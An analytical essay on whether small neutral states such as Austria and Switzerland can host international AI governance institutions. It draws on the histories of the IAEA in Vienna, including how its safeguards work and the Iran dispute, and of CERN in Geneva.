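# Whether small neutral states can host international AI governance institutions on the model of the IAEA and CERN

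## What hosting means, and what neutrality means

A host state is the country where an international institution has its headquarters or facilities. Austria and Switzerland are both small, neutral host states. Vienna has housed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, since 1957. Geneva has housed CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, since 1954. Advocates of international control over artificial intelligence call for an "IAEA for AI" or a "CERN for AI". Could small neutral states host those too, and would their neutrality help?

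On 27 October 2026, Austria's state secretary Alexander Pröll presented a plan for a UN-linked AI centre in Vienna. He did so at an online meeting that Finland and Norway had called on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Austrian government named the IAEA and Vienna's nuclear test-ban organisation as models for the centre, as News.at reported in *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* (2026). In APA-OTS's *Kugler* (2026), a press release from the chancellor's party, the member of parliament Gudrun Kugler counted Austria's neutrality among Vienna's particular strengths as a seat. Her claim connects hosting, which is a legal service that a state performs, with neutrality, which is a status that it holds. The link between the two is weaker than it looks.

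### Neutrality in law and in policy

In international law, a neutral state is one that stays out of an armed conflict between other states. Most states can be neutral in a particular war. Even the United States declared itself neutral in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, as the Swiss Federal Council notes in *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022). A permanently neutral state makes a standing commitment, in law or declared policy, to join no military alliance and no war between other states. The basis of that commitment matters for an institution meant to stay for decades.

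Switzerland's neutrality has the oldest basis. According to the University of Lausanne's chronology, the European powers recognised it in 1815, first in a declaration at the Congress of Vienna on 20 March and then in the second Peace of Paris on 20 November. The federal constitution has charged government and parliament with safeguarding neutrality since 1848. Its drafters treated neutrality as a means to an end and chose not to make it a purpose of the state, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs in *Neutrality* (2026). In the Federal Council's view, Switzerland may also give up its neutrality, because no rule of international law obliges the country to remain neutral.

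Austria is the only other European country whose permanent neutrality has this standing in international law. It acquired that status within a few months, under pressure. According to Austria-Forum's *Neutralität*, an Austrian delegation accepted permanent neutrality "in the manner practised by Switzerland" in the Moscow Memorandum of 15 April 1955. The State Treaty, which ended the Allied occupation, followed on 15 May. In the two short articles of the constitutional law that Austria (1955) adopted on 26 October, the country declares its neutrality "of her own free will", a phrase that is hard to reconcile with the memorandum. It also promises never to join a military alliance or allow foreign military bases on its territory.

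Neither promise rules out an economic or political union, and Austria joined the European Union in 1995. The government now advertises Vienna as the only UN seat inside the EU. But membership is a drawback for a state that wants to be a neutral host, because Austria shares the Union's sanctions and trade rules, while Switzerland decides for itself whether to adopt them.

Singapore represents a looser group of states that are non-aligned only in policy. It stays out of great-power blocs by choice, without a neutrality law or international recognition of its status, so a later government could abandon the policy without changing any law. Not every such state wants a new institution. News.at reported that at the October meeting Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, preferred to begin with practical cooperation, such as a pilot scheme for exchanging information on serious AI incidents.

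A neutral state has few legal duties. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, it must keep out of wars, give the belligerents no military support and deny them the use of its territory. If it regulates private exports of military equipment, it must treat the belligerents alike. These duties concern wars between states, so a peacetime contest over chips and AI models does not trigger them. Even for cyber operations in a war, Switzerland's Federal Council leaves open how the rules on territory would apply. Everything beyond these duties is neutrality policy, the measures a state chooses to take so that others will believe in its neutrality. States have wide discretion over this policy. Switzerland, for example, adopted EU sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and still calls itself neutral. In the rivalry between the United States and China over AI, a host's neutrality is therefore almost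 entirely a matter of reputation.

The Swiss government counts hosting among its "good offices", the services that a third state offers to help others keep the peace. The Federal Council says that neutrality is "no longer an absolute requirement" for these, though it still lends Swiss efforts credibility, and that powerful states can offer them too. This view carries some weight because few governments would gain more from claiming that neutrality is essential. The UN's choice of headquarters also supports it, since New York, the most important of the four cities (the others are Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi), is in a NATO country.

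### What a headquarters agreement grants

The service a host provides is easier to define, because the parties write it down in a headquarters agreement, a treaty that fixes the status of the institution's premises, staff, property and communications. The IAEA's is the *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria*, signed on 11 December 1957. Its 52 sections give a good idea of what an AI body could ask for.

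Its central rule is inviolability, which means that host authorities may not enter, search or seize an institution's premises or archives without its consent. Under section 9, Austrian officials may not enter the site on duty without the consent of the agency's Director General, and nobody may serve court papers there without the same consent. Section 21 protects the archives wherever they are. Austrian law still applies on the site, and Austrian courts have jurisdiction over what happens there, except where the agreement provides otherwise. The important exception is section 8, which lets the agency make its own regulations for the site where its work requires them. These regulations override any Austrian law that conflicts with them, and if Austria disputes one, it stays in force until the dispute is settled. In return, the agency must not let the site become a refuge for people avoiding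 arrest.

Section 19 gives the agency immunity from every form of legal process. The agency can waive this immunity in a particular case, but the waiver never extends to enforcement, so a claimant who won in court still could not seize the agency's property. Section 20 rules out search, confiscation and expropriation, even by act of parliament. Officials have immunity for what they say and do in their official capacity, and keep it after they leave. If an AI body had the same immunities, a company that disliked a finding about its model could not sue the body in Vienna, or sue its staff for writing the report.

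Section 22, on taxes, is partly a perk, but it also exempts the agency's official imports and exports from prohibitions and restrictions, expressly including scientific and industrial equipment of any kind. With the same clause, an AI institution could import servers without an Austrian licence, though it might still need an American one. The clause binds only Austria, and the exporting state sets export controls, the rules on which foreign countries or users may receive a technology.

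The provisions on travel matter most to an institution whose members are on bad terms. Austria must ease the entry of governors, delegates, staff, experts and invited guests (section 27), and must issue any visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible", though no deadline is set. It may not refuse entry, or order someone to leave, because of anything that person did in an official capacity for the agency. It may expel someone only for abusing the right of residence, and only with the foreign minister's approval. If the person represents a state, the minister must first consult that state. Section 48 extends the whole agreement to states with which Austria has no diplomatic relations, so a delegate from a government that Austria does not recognise has the same right to travel to meetings as a delegate from Germany.

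Under Section 15, official messages to and from the agency are immune from censorship and interception, and the agency may use codes, couriers and sealed bags on the same terms as an embassy. This promise, too, binds only Austria, which cannot commit other countries' intelligence services to it.

If Austria comes to regard the IAEA as a security risk, it may want to take precautions that affect their headquarters agreement. Section 47 obliges it to approach the agency quickly so that the two can decide together how to protect the agency's interests. Three arbitrators decide disputes that the two cannot settle by negotiation. Austria also cannot end the agreement by itself. The agreement lapses only if both sides agree or if the agency moves its permanent headquarters out of the country. This limit on termination may be the most valuable protection for an institution that may one day report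 something unwelcome to its host.

Much of the rest is routine administration. Austria must provide police at the perimeter and, if the power supply is in danger, give the agency's needs the same priority as those of essential government offices. The IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* adds supplements on turnover tax, a staff shop and pensions. The Bundeskanzleramt's *Vortrag an den Ministerrat* (2026) shows the Austrian cabinet still dealing with such matters, appointing its representative to the committee that runs a joint repair fund for the Vienna International Centre, the complex where the agency has its offices.

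None of these clauses depends on Austria's neutrality, and a NATO member could sign the same text and keep to it. The agreement also gives the agency no rights outside Austria. An inspector's right to enter a nuclear plant in another country has to come from that country's consent.

### An inspectorate and a laboratory

The slogans "IAEA for AI" and "CERN for AI" describe different institutions. The first would be an AI inspectorate, an international body that checks whether developers or states keep to agreed limits or safety standards. This checking is called verification, and it gives one party to an agreement confidence that another is keeping it. The second would be a joint AI laboratory, which would do AI research or build models with pooled money and computers.

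The laboratory idea is the older of the two. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's methods, called for a "CERN for AI" in 2017. Chatham House, the London policy institute, lists Marcus among those who think such a body could take safety research beyond the reach of any single firm or nation. Some supporters want it to build safer systems of its own, while others want it to study safety and leave development to companies.

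In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an international oversight body similar to the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on what AI governance could learn from the nuclear case. Many critics think the two technologies are too different for the comparison to hold. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where it doesn't fit, because we can learn from the differences.

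The two models are easy to conflate, and the first plans for nuclear control combined them deliberately. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, both American proposals of 1946, would have given a single international organisation control over nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities, so the same body would have policed the technology and run it. Austria's proposal also mixes the models, though to a lesser degree. It is modelled on an inspectorate, but in APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026) Pröll describes a centre where experts would study the capabilities of powerful AI systems, and rules out new bans or additional regulation.

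An inspectorate and a research laboratory need very different things from a host. An inspectorate does much of its work in other people's buildings. Its seat holds offices, meeting rooms, confidential reports and perhaps a laboratory for analysis, and a city with good flight connections and a sound headquarters agreement can provide most of that. A research laboratory works on site, so it would need compute (the specialised chips, and the calculations done on them, that train and run AI models), a supplier willing to sell it, land and a great deal of electricity. It might also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights would have the model itself, not just a report about it. Even a laboratory that builds no models would face this risk. Chatham House notes that researchers may need to copy a company's model to evaluate it properly,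 and that this could spread the model before anyone has tested it enough.

### Three tests for a host

A rival's membership in an institution is evidence that it accepts the seat, but a rival may stay out for reasons unrelated to location. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance. Choosing a different host city would not have removed that objection. The test is therefore whether states that were otherwise ready to join cared where the institution sat, and whether a neutral seat persuaded any states that would have rejected a different location.

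A headquarters agreement protects an institution well against interference by its host. It offers less protection against foreign spies, a supplier that cuts off equipment, or a powerful neighbour that pressures the host government. Against these threats, a small state relies on its police, its counter-intelligence service and its diplomatic influence. How much protection is enough depends on what the institution holds, and a host that can protect inspection files may be unable to protect the weights of a frontier model.

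The hardest test is whether the location affected what the institution achieved. A body can do well in a neutral city for other reasons, such as a strong treaty or great powers that wanted it to work. We cannot observe how the IAEA would have done during the Cold War in a non-neutral city such as Brussels. Some evidence is still relevant, such as negotiators choosing a place because it was neutral, or scientists from hostile blocs continuing to meet there when they could not meet elsewhere. The most informative comparison is with similar institutions in countries that were never neutral. If those did equally well, neutrality was probably not what mattered.

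## The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna

The IAEA is the best evidence that an institution based in a neutral country can attract rival powers. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped write its founding treaty, the Statute, and joined at the start. They also agreed to put the agency in Austria, which had been neutral for about a year.

The agency originated in a speech President Eisenhower gave at the UN in December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to hand part of their fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) to an international agency, which would share it out for power stations, medicine and farming. Twelve states, including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India, met in Washington in early 1956 to work on the agency's Statute. They argued at length about inspections and seats on the governing board, but much less about where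 the agency should be located.

### How Vienna won the seat

Several states wanted the IAEA's permanent headquarters to be in a neutral country because of Cold War tensions, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich writes in the IAEA Bulletin (2013), but not all the candidate cities were in neutral countries. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (1997), the agency's official history, lists Vienna, Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro, and Roehrlich also mentions New York and Stockholm. Denmark was a founding member of NATO, and Brazil had a defence pact with the United States.

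American officials disagreed about where the agency should have its seat. Willard Libby, a member of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, told colleagues in March 1956 that it should be in New York, according to the commission's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956). The commission later made the United States its first choice and Geneva its second.

On 24 May 1956, C. Burke Elbrick, an official in the U.S. State Department's European bureau, reported in a confidential memorandum, *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*, that Austria had been canvassing UN members since March and that Vienna was far in the lead. India and other Asian and African states supported it, as did the Soviet bloc and many Western European governments. The Latin Americans seemed to be waiting to see what Washington would do. Geneva was the only other city mentioned favourably, and Moscow seemed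 willing to accept it too. Geneva's supporters could point to its technical facilities, but Elbrick thought that opposing Vienna would be extremely difficult and would probably fail.

The memorandum lists the arguments that a senior colleague could expect to hear when the Austrian ambassador, Karl Gruber, visited. They hardly rely on Austria's neutrality. Gruber was likely to say that Austria was neutral only in the military sense and had joined the Council of Europe the month before. He was also expected to argue that the United States, which had put over a billion dollars into Austria since the war, should show that it still regarded the country as part of the West. On this argument, opposing Vienna would let the Soviets claim that the West had abandoned Austria, while accepting it would let Washington save its disputes with Moscow and Delhi for harder questions. Gruber could also point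 out that Austria, unlike Switzerland, belonged to the UN.

Austria was presenting itself to Washington as a Western country while the Soviet bloc was supporting it. In a review of Roehrlich's book *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) describes the choice of Vienna as the result of careful negotiations between the great powers. That is fair, but the memorandum suggests that Austria had already done much to secure the choice before Washington decided.

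Fischer puts more weight on geography. Vienna stood on the frontier between the Western and Soviet spheres of influence, and both Washington and Moscow could accept it. The agency also expected to store large amounts of fissile material, which pointed to a neutral site on that frontier. This second reason soon lost its force, because the great store of fissile material never came into being. (When the agency did set up a reserve of uranium fuel decades later, it put it in Kazakhstan.)

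The conference that approved the Statute in New York in October 1956 also passed a resolution in favour of Vienna as the agency's seat. The formal decision belonged to the agency's members, who confirmed the choice a year later at their first General Conference, held in Vienna.

Austria had a stronger motive than its rivals for hosting the agency. Fischer recounts in a note that Heinz Haymerle, a senior official in Austria's foreign ministry, explained it much later at a private lunch. Haymerle said that when Nazi Germany annexed Austria, nobody but Mexico noticed, and that with an international organisation in Vienna, people would notice the next time. The Austrian history museum's page on the city's UN complex, hdgö's *August 1979, Vienna*, likewise calls hosting an insurance policy for a small neutral country between nuclear powers. Austria was therefore hoping that the agency would protect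 its neutrality, whereas the usual argument is that a host's neutrality helps the institution.

Neutrality probably narrowed the field, since the two cities left by May 1956, Vienna and Geneva, were both in neutral countries. But it can't explain why Vienna won, because the powers had recognised Swiss neutrality 140 years earlier, while Austria's was new and untested. Austria won because it was a UN member, campaigned energetically and had the appeal of a country that had just regained its independence. We don't know whether the Soviet Union would have refused Copenhagen, because it never had to decide.

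In its report on the 1957 conference, the United States Delegation (1958) noted that many members would also have preferred a first Director General from a neutral country and feared an open fight between the superpowers. The job went to an American, the former congressman Sterling Cole. The Soviets chose not to oppose him, earned praise for statesmanship, and hinted that a Soviet national should come next. No Soviet national ever held the post, and two Swedes, whose country was then neutral, led the agency from 1961 to 1997. The episode suggests that Moscow could accept considerable American influence in the agency. Perhaps having the headquarters in Vienna made that easier, although the delegation did not make that link in its report.

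In July 1959 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain jointly asked Austria to host a planned body for policing a nuclear test ban, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *A-Test Ban Body*. It was the second time in three years that the three governments, which agreed on little, had chosen Vienna. The planned body was never created, and the test-ban organisation now in Vienna dates from the 1990s.

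### What Austria gave, and what it did not get

Besides the immunities in the headquarters agreement, Austria provided the agency's first headquarters, the former Grand Hotel on the Kärntner Ring. A supplementary agreement of June 1958, which the IAEA published with the main text, set the rent at one schilling a year. Austria undertook to end the existing leases, convert the building at its own expense, and move a telephone switchboard over from the music academy. If the agency ran short of offices, the cabinet would give "sympathetic consideration" to adding two floors at Austria's cost. The agency paid for running costs and ordinary maintenance. It could leave on six months' notice, but Austria could not revoke the agreement.

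The agency stayed on the Kärntner Ring until 1979, when it moved to the new Vienna International Centre. By then it had built laboratories at Seibersdorf, a village south-east of the capital. Section 5 of the earlier headquarters agreement lets the agency run research facilities of any type, although it must agree precautions with the Austrian authorities where a facility might be dangerous. Section 6 obliges Austria to help the agency find premises outside the main site. The laboratories later got their own agreement, which the Board of Governors approved in February 1982, according to the IAEA's list of agreements with Austria.

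Section 49 could affect any new institution in Vienna. If Austria gives another intergovernmental organisation better terms than the IAEA has, it must extend those terms to the IAEA. An AI body that negotiated wider privileges would therefore make hosting more burdensome for Austria, because the IAEA, the country's largest international organisation, could claim the same privileges.

Hosting the IAEA gives Austria no say over inspections. The headquarters agreement doesn't let it choose inspectors, see their reports before other members do, or approve their findings. Section 46 also protects Austria, since hosting alone doesn't make it responsible under international law for what the agency does. Like any ordinary member, Austria votes in the General Conference and joins the Board only when other members elect it.

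The agency has just as little control over its host. In 1970 the Austrian public broadcaster showed a satirical programme that portrayed the IAEA as an organiser of needless conferences and cocktail parties. The Director General, Sigvard Eklund, tried to stop a repeat and failed. The agency's premises and archives were inviolable, but this gave him no power over Austrian television. The University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA* recounts that he then complained to the foreign minister, Kurt Waldheim, that the authorities had allowed a malicious attack on the agency's integrity.

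Austria and the IAEA also disagreed over nuclear energy, which the agency exists partly to promote. In a referendum on 5 November 1978, 50.5 percent of Austrian voters rejected opening the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The plant was finished but never produced power. Parliament banned nuclear power that year and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999. The agency carried on as before, though Austria's only reactor is now a small research reactor at a Vienna university. An inspectorate can recruit its experts abroad, and it evidently doesn't need a host country that has its own industry or even supports the technology.

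### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the agency's system for detecting whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) established* traces them to the controls that the United States set up for its own nuclear facilities in 1948 and the conditions it attached to nuclear exports from 1951. In the Washington talks of 1956, the American delegation proposed similar detailed rules, most of which went into Article XII of the Statute.

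The Statute gives the agency no general right to inspect its members, so each state has to accept safeguards in a separate agreement. Most of these agreements now follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards.

The state first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has and where. It also provides the design of each facility so that inspectors know where material enters, where it leaves and where to measure it. After that, it reports every significant change in its stocks.

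The next step is bookkeeping, or material accounting. Inspectors divide the state's facilities into areas and draw up a balance for each, usually once a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the gap between recorded and measured material would be zero. In plants that handle powders and liquids it rarely is, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. So the inspectors ask whether the gap is bigger than measurement error can explain. At a large plant this test is weak. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard.

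The agency also relies on seals and cameras so that inspectors don't have to measure everything again at each visit. A seal on a container or a reactor lid shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera over a storage pond records whether anyone has moved the fuel. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors may have to rebuild the whole record.

During an inspection, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, check seals and measure a selection of the material with radiation detectors. They also take samples for the laboratories at Seibersdorf and a network of partner laboratories in member states. Some samples come from the declared material and show whether its composition matches the records. Others are swipes, pieces of cloth that inspectors wipe over walls and equipment. A few microscopic particles on the cloth can show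 that a plant has enriched uranium (raised its share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs) beyond the level the state declared.

If inspectors find a discrepancy, the agency asks the state to explain it. Inspectors report unresolved cases to the Director General, who passes them to the Board of Governors, which now has 35 members. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its agreement. If so, the Board can call on the state to correct the violation, and the Statute requires it to report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership privileges, which the Conference can do by a two-thirds majority. Stronger measures are up to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

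To judge how much missing material matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, but critics consider them too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

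The significant quantity determines how small a loss inspectors need to catch. How often they visit also depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts, and the agency bases its standard targets on estimates of that time. It estimates days to weeks for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, and one to three months if the same material is in spent fuel. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations, would take three to twelve months because it needs further enrichment first.

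| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

A store with more than 8 kg of separated plutonium needs a check about once a month, while a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel may need a full check only once a year. The agency can lengthen these intervals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material. An AI inspectorate would need its own equivalent of the significant quantity before it could plan its visits this way.

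### What made the inspectors stronger

The agency's safeguards did not work reasonably well from the beginning, which suggests that Vienna's neutrality does not explain the agency's success. In the Statute negotiations, the Soviet Union tried to limit the agency's responsibilities and budget. India opposed extensive safeguards and, with some French support, fought to exempt natural uranium. Several developing countries compared the American proposals to colonialism. The United States and its allies saved most of the text, but they could not make any country use the safeguards.

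The founders had expected the agency to supply nuclear material and equipment itself and to attach safeguards to each project, but few states asked it for supplies. Importers found it simpler, and no more expensive, to buy from the manufacturer, usually an American company. In the 1960s, Fischer explains, the agency applied most safeguards because a supplier and a customer had asked it to police their contract. Some customers presented the request as their own choice, but in practice the supplier had made it a condition of the sale. The inspectors' leverage at this time came from American reactors and fuel, and it would have been the same if the headquarters had been in another country.

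The NPT greatly expanded the agency's work. The United States and the Soviet Union had disagreed about safeguards in 1956, but both now pressed for the same treaty. Moscow had come to see inspections as a way to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The legal basis for the inspections was a clause in the agency's Statute that allows any state to request safeguards on its own activities. Thailand had added the clause at the New York conference, apparently at American prompting. Some delegates had laughed at it because they thought no sensible government would ask to be inspected, but dozens did so under the NPT. Even so, the agency made its first report to the Security Council only in 1981, after 24 years in Vienna.

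Iraq exposed the next weakness in the safeguards system, which had checked whether the country's declaration was correct but had done little to find out whether it was complete. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared material was in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the agency much wider powers to search the country. Inspectors then uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a nuclear centre they had been visiting for years.

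The Board responded by confirming that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. In the mid-1990s the agency began taking swipe samples routinely. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement. Under it, a state declares much more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and gives inspectors access at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and a state that has never accepted it remains under the older rules.

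The agency was based in Vienna both before and after the NPT and the Iraqi discovery, so its location can't explain why it grew stronger. The changes came when the superpowers wanted the same thing, and when a failure embarrassed the governments that controlled the Board. The location could still have been necessary, since the Soviets might have left an agency based in New York during one of the Cold War's bad years. But the early record gives this idea only modest support. Roehrlich writes in the IAEA Bulletin that the cooperative mood diplomats later called the "spirit of Vienna" was already present at the 1956 drafting talks in Washington.

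Vienna's neutrality did not bring the People's Republic of China into the IAEA any sooner. For the agency's first 14 years, the obstacle was the rival government in Taiwan, which held the Chinese seat with American support. The Board recognised Beijing in 1971, but Beijing did not decide to join until 1983.

### Iran and the limits of a seat

The agency loses information when an inspected state stops cooperating, as happened in Iran even before 2025. In February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In 2022 it removed many of the agency's cameras. Inspectors could still visit declared enrichment plants, but they could no longer follow the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

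On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran then passed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required its Supreme National Security Council to approve every inspection. The remaining inspectors left the country in early July.

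The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent just before the attacks. At that level, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Under the agency's schedule, inspectors should check such material every month. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had lost track of the declared stocks and that a check was long overdue.

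Diplomacy restored only part of the inspectors' access. In September 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Later that month, the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal came back into force because Britain, France and Germany had triggered their return. In November, after the Board demanded information about the missing uranium, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. By January 2026 inspectors had returned to declared facilities that had not been bombed, but Iran had still not let them into the three sites that the United States had struck.

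Iranian officials accused Grossi of bias and said that the Board's resolution had given Israel a pretext. They objected to the agency's leadership and the Western governments on the Board, and Austria's neutrality gave them no reason to think better of either. Austria could do little. It had promised Iran's delegates entry, visas and diplomatic protection, and they kept attending Board meetings in Vienna while inspectors could not get into Fordow.

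## CERN in Geneva

Unlike the IAEA, CERN never had both superpowers as members. Its founders were 12 European states, eight of them already in NATO, and a NATO country very nearly became the host. CERN is therefore weak evidence that a neutral seat brings rivals together. It is better evidence of what a neutral host can demand in return for its land, and of what happens when an institution takes a side and its host can't stop it.

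### How Geneva won

The idea for CERN came from physicists who saw that no European government would pay alone for machines like those in the United States. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint institution at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi got UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, to support regional laboratories. UNESCO then invited all its European members to a conference in Paris in December 1951. The countries of Eastern Europe did not reply, according to Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), so the Soviet bloc was already absent when the choice of site was debated.

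Four governments offered sites: Geneva, Copenhagen, Longjumeau near Paris, and Arnhem in the Netherlands. Lew Kowarski, a physicist who led the group planning the laboratory, had sent all the local authorities the same questionnaire. When the delegates met in Amsterdam in early October 1952, they agreed within a day that every site met the technical requirements, and the rest of the decision was political. *CERN* (2024), an anniversary account by the Dutch particle-physics institute Nikhef, retells the politics from the official history.

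Copenhagen had Niels Bohr, the most famous physicist in Europe, which both helped and hurt its bid. Delegates found the city remote, cold and a bit too dominated by Bohr. The British had first backed Bohr but later decided that Denmark was too close to Russia. The Danes withdrew on condition that Copenhagen became the centre for theoretical work. France dropped out next, mainly because many countries wanted the laboratory in a smaller and less dominant state.

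That left Geneva and Arnhem. France and Italy supported the Swiss, while the northern countries, Britain and West Germany preferred the Dutch, whom they knew better. The Dutch delegate, Jan Hendrik Bannier, said thirty years later that the French would have walked out if the fight had gone on long, and that insisting on Arnhem could have endangered the project. The Netherlands gave way, and the minutes record a unanimous decision.

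CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice of Geneva to the city's central location, Switzerland's neutrality during the war and the international organisations already there. Neutrality clearly helped, but about half the delegations in the final round were content with a NATO country. France was eliminated because of its size and influence, an objection that applied no more to a small NATO member like the Netherlands than to Switzerland.

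### What the Swiss asked for

Swiss neutrality affected CERN's rules more than the choice of its site. Switzerland had little money to offer and was not a leader in nuclear physics, but its government had leverage because Geneva had been a likely site from the start, as Strasser (2009) shows in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe*. In 1951 the foreign ministry sent its delegation to Paris with non-negotiable conditions: the laboratory had to be open to all European countries, including those in the East, do nothing in secret, and pursue only scientific and civilian goals.

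Openness to the East was the difficult issue. The French and Italian delegates said informally that they wanted only Western European members, because the East would gain useful information and give none back. Britain wanted the Commonwealth and the United States to be able to join as well. The British thought an Atlantic membership would show that CERN was separate from European integration, but the Swiss thought it would make CERN look like a military alliance. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, feared "a new organization of the Western bloc" and was ready to give up hosting CERN if it became one.

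The negotiators adopted a French formula under which any state could apply to join and any member could veto the application. Poland and the United States were therefore both eligible, but a single member could keep either out. The historian John Krige, whom Strasser quotes, wrote that this "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality of exclusivity". That seems right. Switzerland had needed Eastern membership to be possible to protect its neutrality policy, and it accepted a rule that let Eastern states apply without guaranteeing their admission.

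The Swiss got much more of what they wanted on secrecy and military work, partly because the physicists wanted the same thing. Scientists who had watched the American national laboratories did not want to ask permission to publish. They also chose to build particle accelerators rather than a reactor, which would have produced plutonium. Under Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The publication rule reinforces the military ban, since governments have little reason to put weapons research in a laboratory that publishes everything.

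Swiss neutrality policy excluded military research with other countries, but Switzerland had its own programme to develop an atomic bomb at the time. In 1951 it had reluctantly signed an agreement with the United States that severely limited Swiss exports to Eastern Europe, and critics at home said it had submitted to American interests. CERN appealed to Bern partly because it made Swiss diplomacy look independent again.

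### The vote of June 1953

Many people in Geneva did not believe a nuclear laboratory could be harmless. The canton's Communist party collected signatures for a popular vote on banning it. One of its leaders, Jean Vincent, argued that CERN's backers were exploiting Swiss neutrality to shelter an institute that would do military research for the United States. He warned that Geneva would become a target in a new war. Conservative newspapers also worried about neutrality, and according to Nikhef, the Red Cross campaigned against the laboratory. Other opponents feared dangerous emissions.

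Supporters replied that the research would be purely scientific and would produce neither weapons nor power. According to a local history by the municipality of Meyrin, where CERN was to be built, they pointed out that Zurich's university already had small accelerators in the middle of the city. They also promised business for Geneva and joint work with its university. They answered the charge that CERN was a Western military project by saying that some of its members were outside NATO and that any state could apply.

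At the end of June 1953, Geneva's voters rejected the proposed ban on the laboratory by 16,539 to 7,332, with 69 percent against. Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1953) reported that Geneva had rejected a bill to prohibit the laboratory, though some accounts describe the vote as one to approve CERN. The CERN convention opened for signature in Paris a few days later.

The opponents were wrong about military research at CERN, but their wider argument was partly right. Article II limits CERN's own work and can't stop an army from reading its publications. Article III lets member states withhold any information if they think sharing it would harm their security. And a country that hosts a strategically important laboratory takes on a risk, regardless of the laboratory's charter. The voters judged this risk to be small for a machine used to study the insides of atoms.

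### Who decides and who pays

CERN now has 25 member states, listed with their joining dates in CERN's *Our Member States*, and 21 of them are in NATO. Each state has one vote on the Council, CERN's highest authority, and sends two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though the Council tries to get close to unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The convention requires two-thirds of the votes cast for the budget, two-thirds of all members to appoint a Director-General, and unanimity to admit a new state. The staff may not take instructions from any government, including the Swiss one.

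Members pay according to their income. Every three years the Council sets a scale based on each country's average net national income over the latest three years for which there are figures:

a member's share = its average national income ÷ the combined average income of all members

The Council may cap any one state's share and reduce the contribution of a poorer country. A state that joins late makes a special payment towards the equipment the others have already bought. A state that falls about two years behind with its contributions normally loses its vote.

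This arrangement gave the large states little formal power relative to their contributions. France, West Germany and Britain provided almost three-quarters of the original funds but had only three of the 12 votes, too few to block a budget if everyone voted. The Netherlands agreed to pay 3.65 percent and had the same vote as France. The large states' main protection was that they could leave. Governments accepted these terms for particle physics, where losing a vote might have a minor consequence such as a smaller magnet. They would probably not accept them for something they considered vital to their security.

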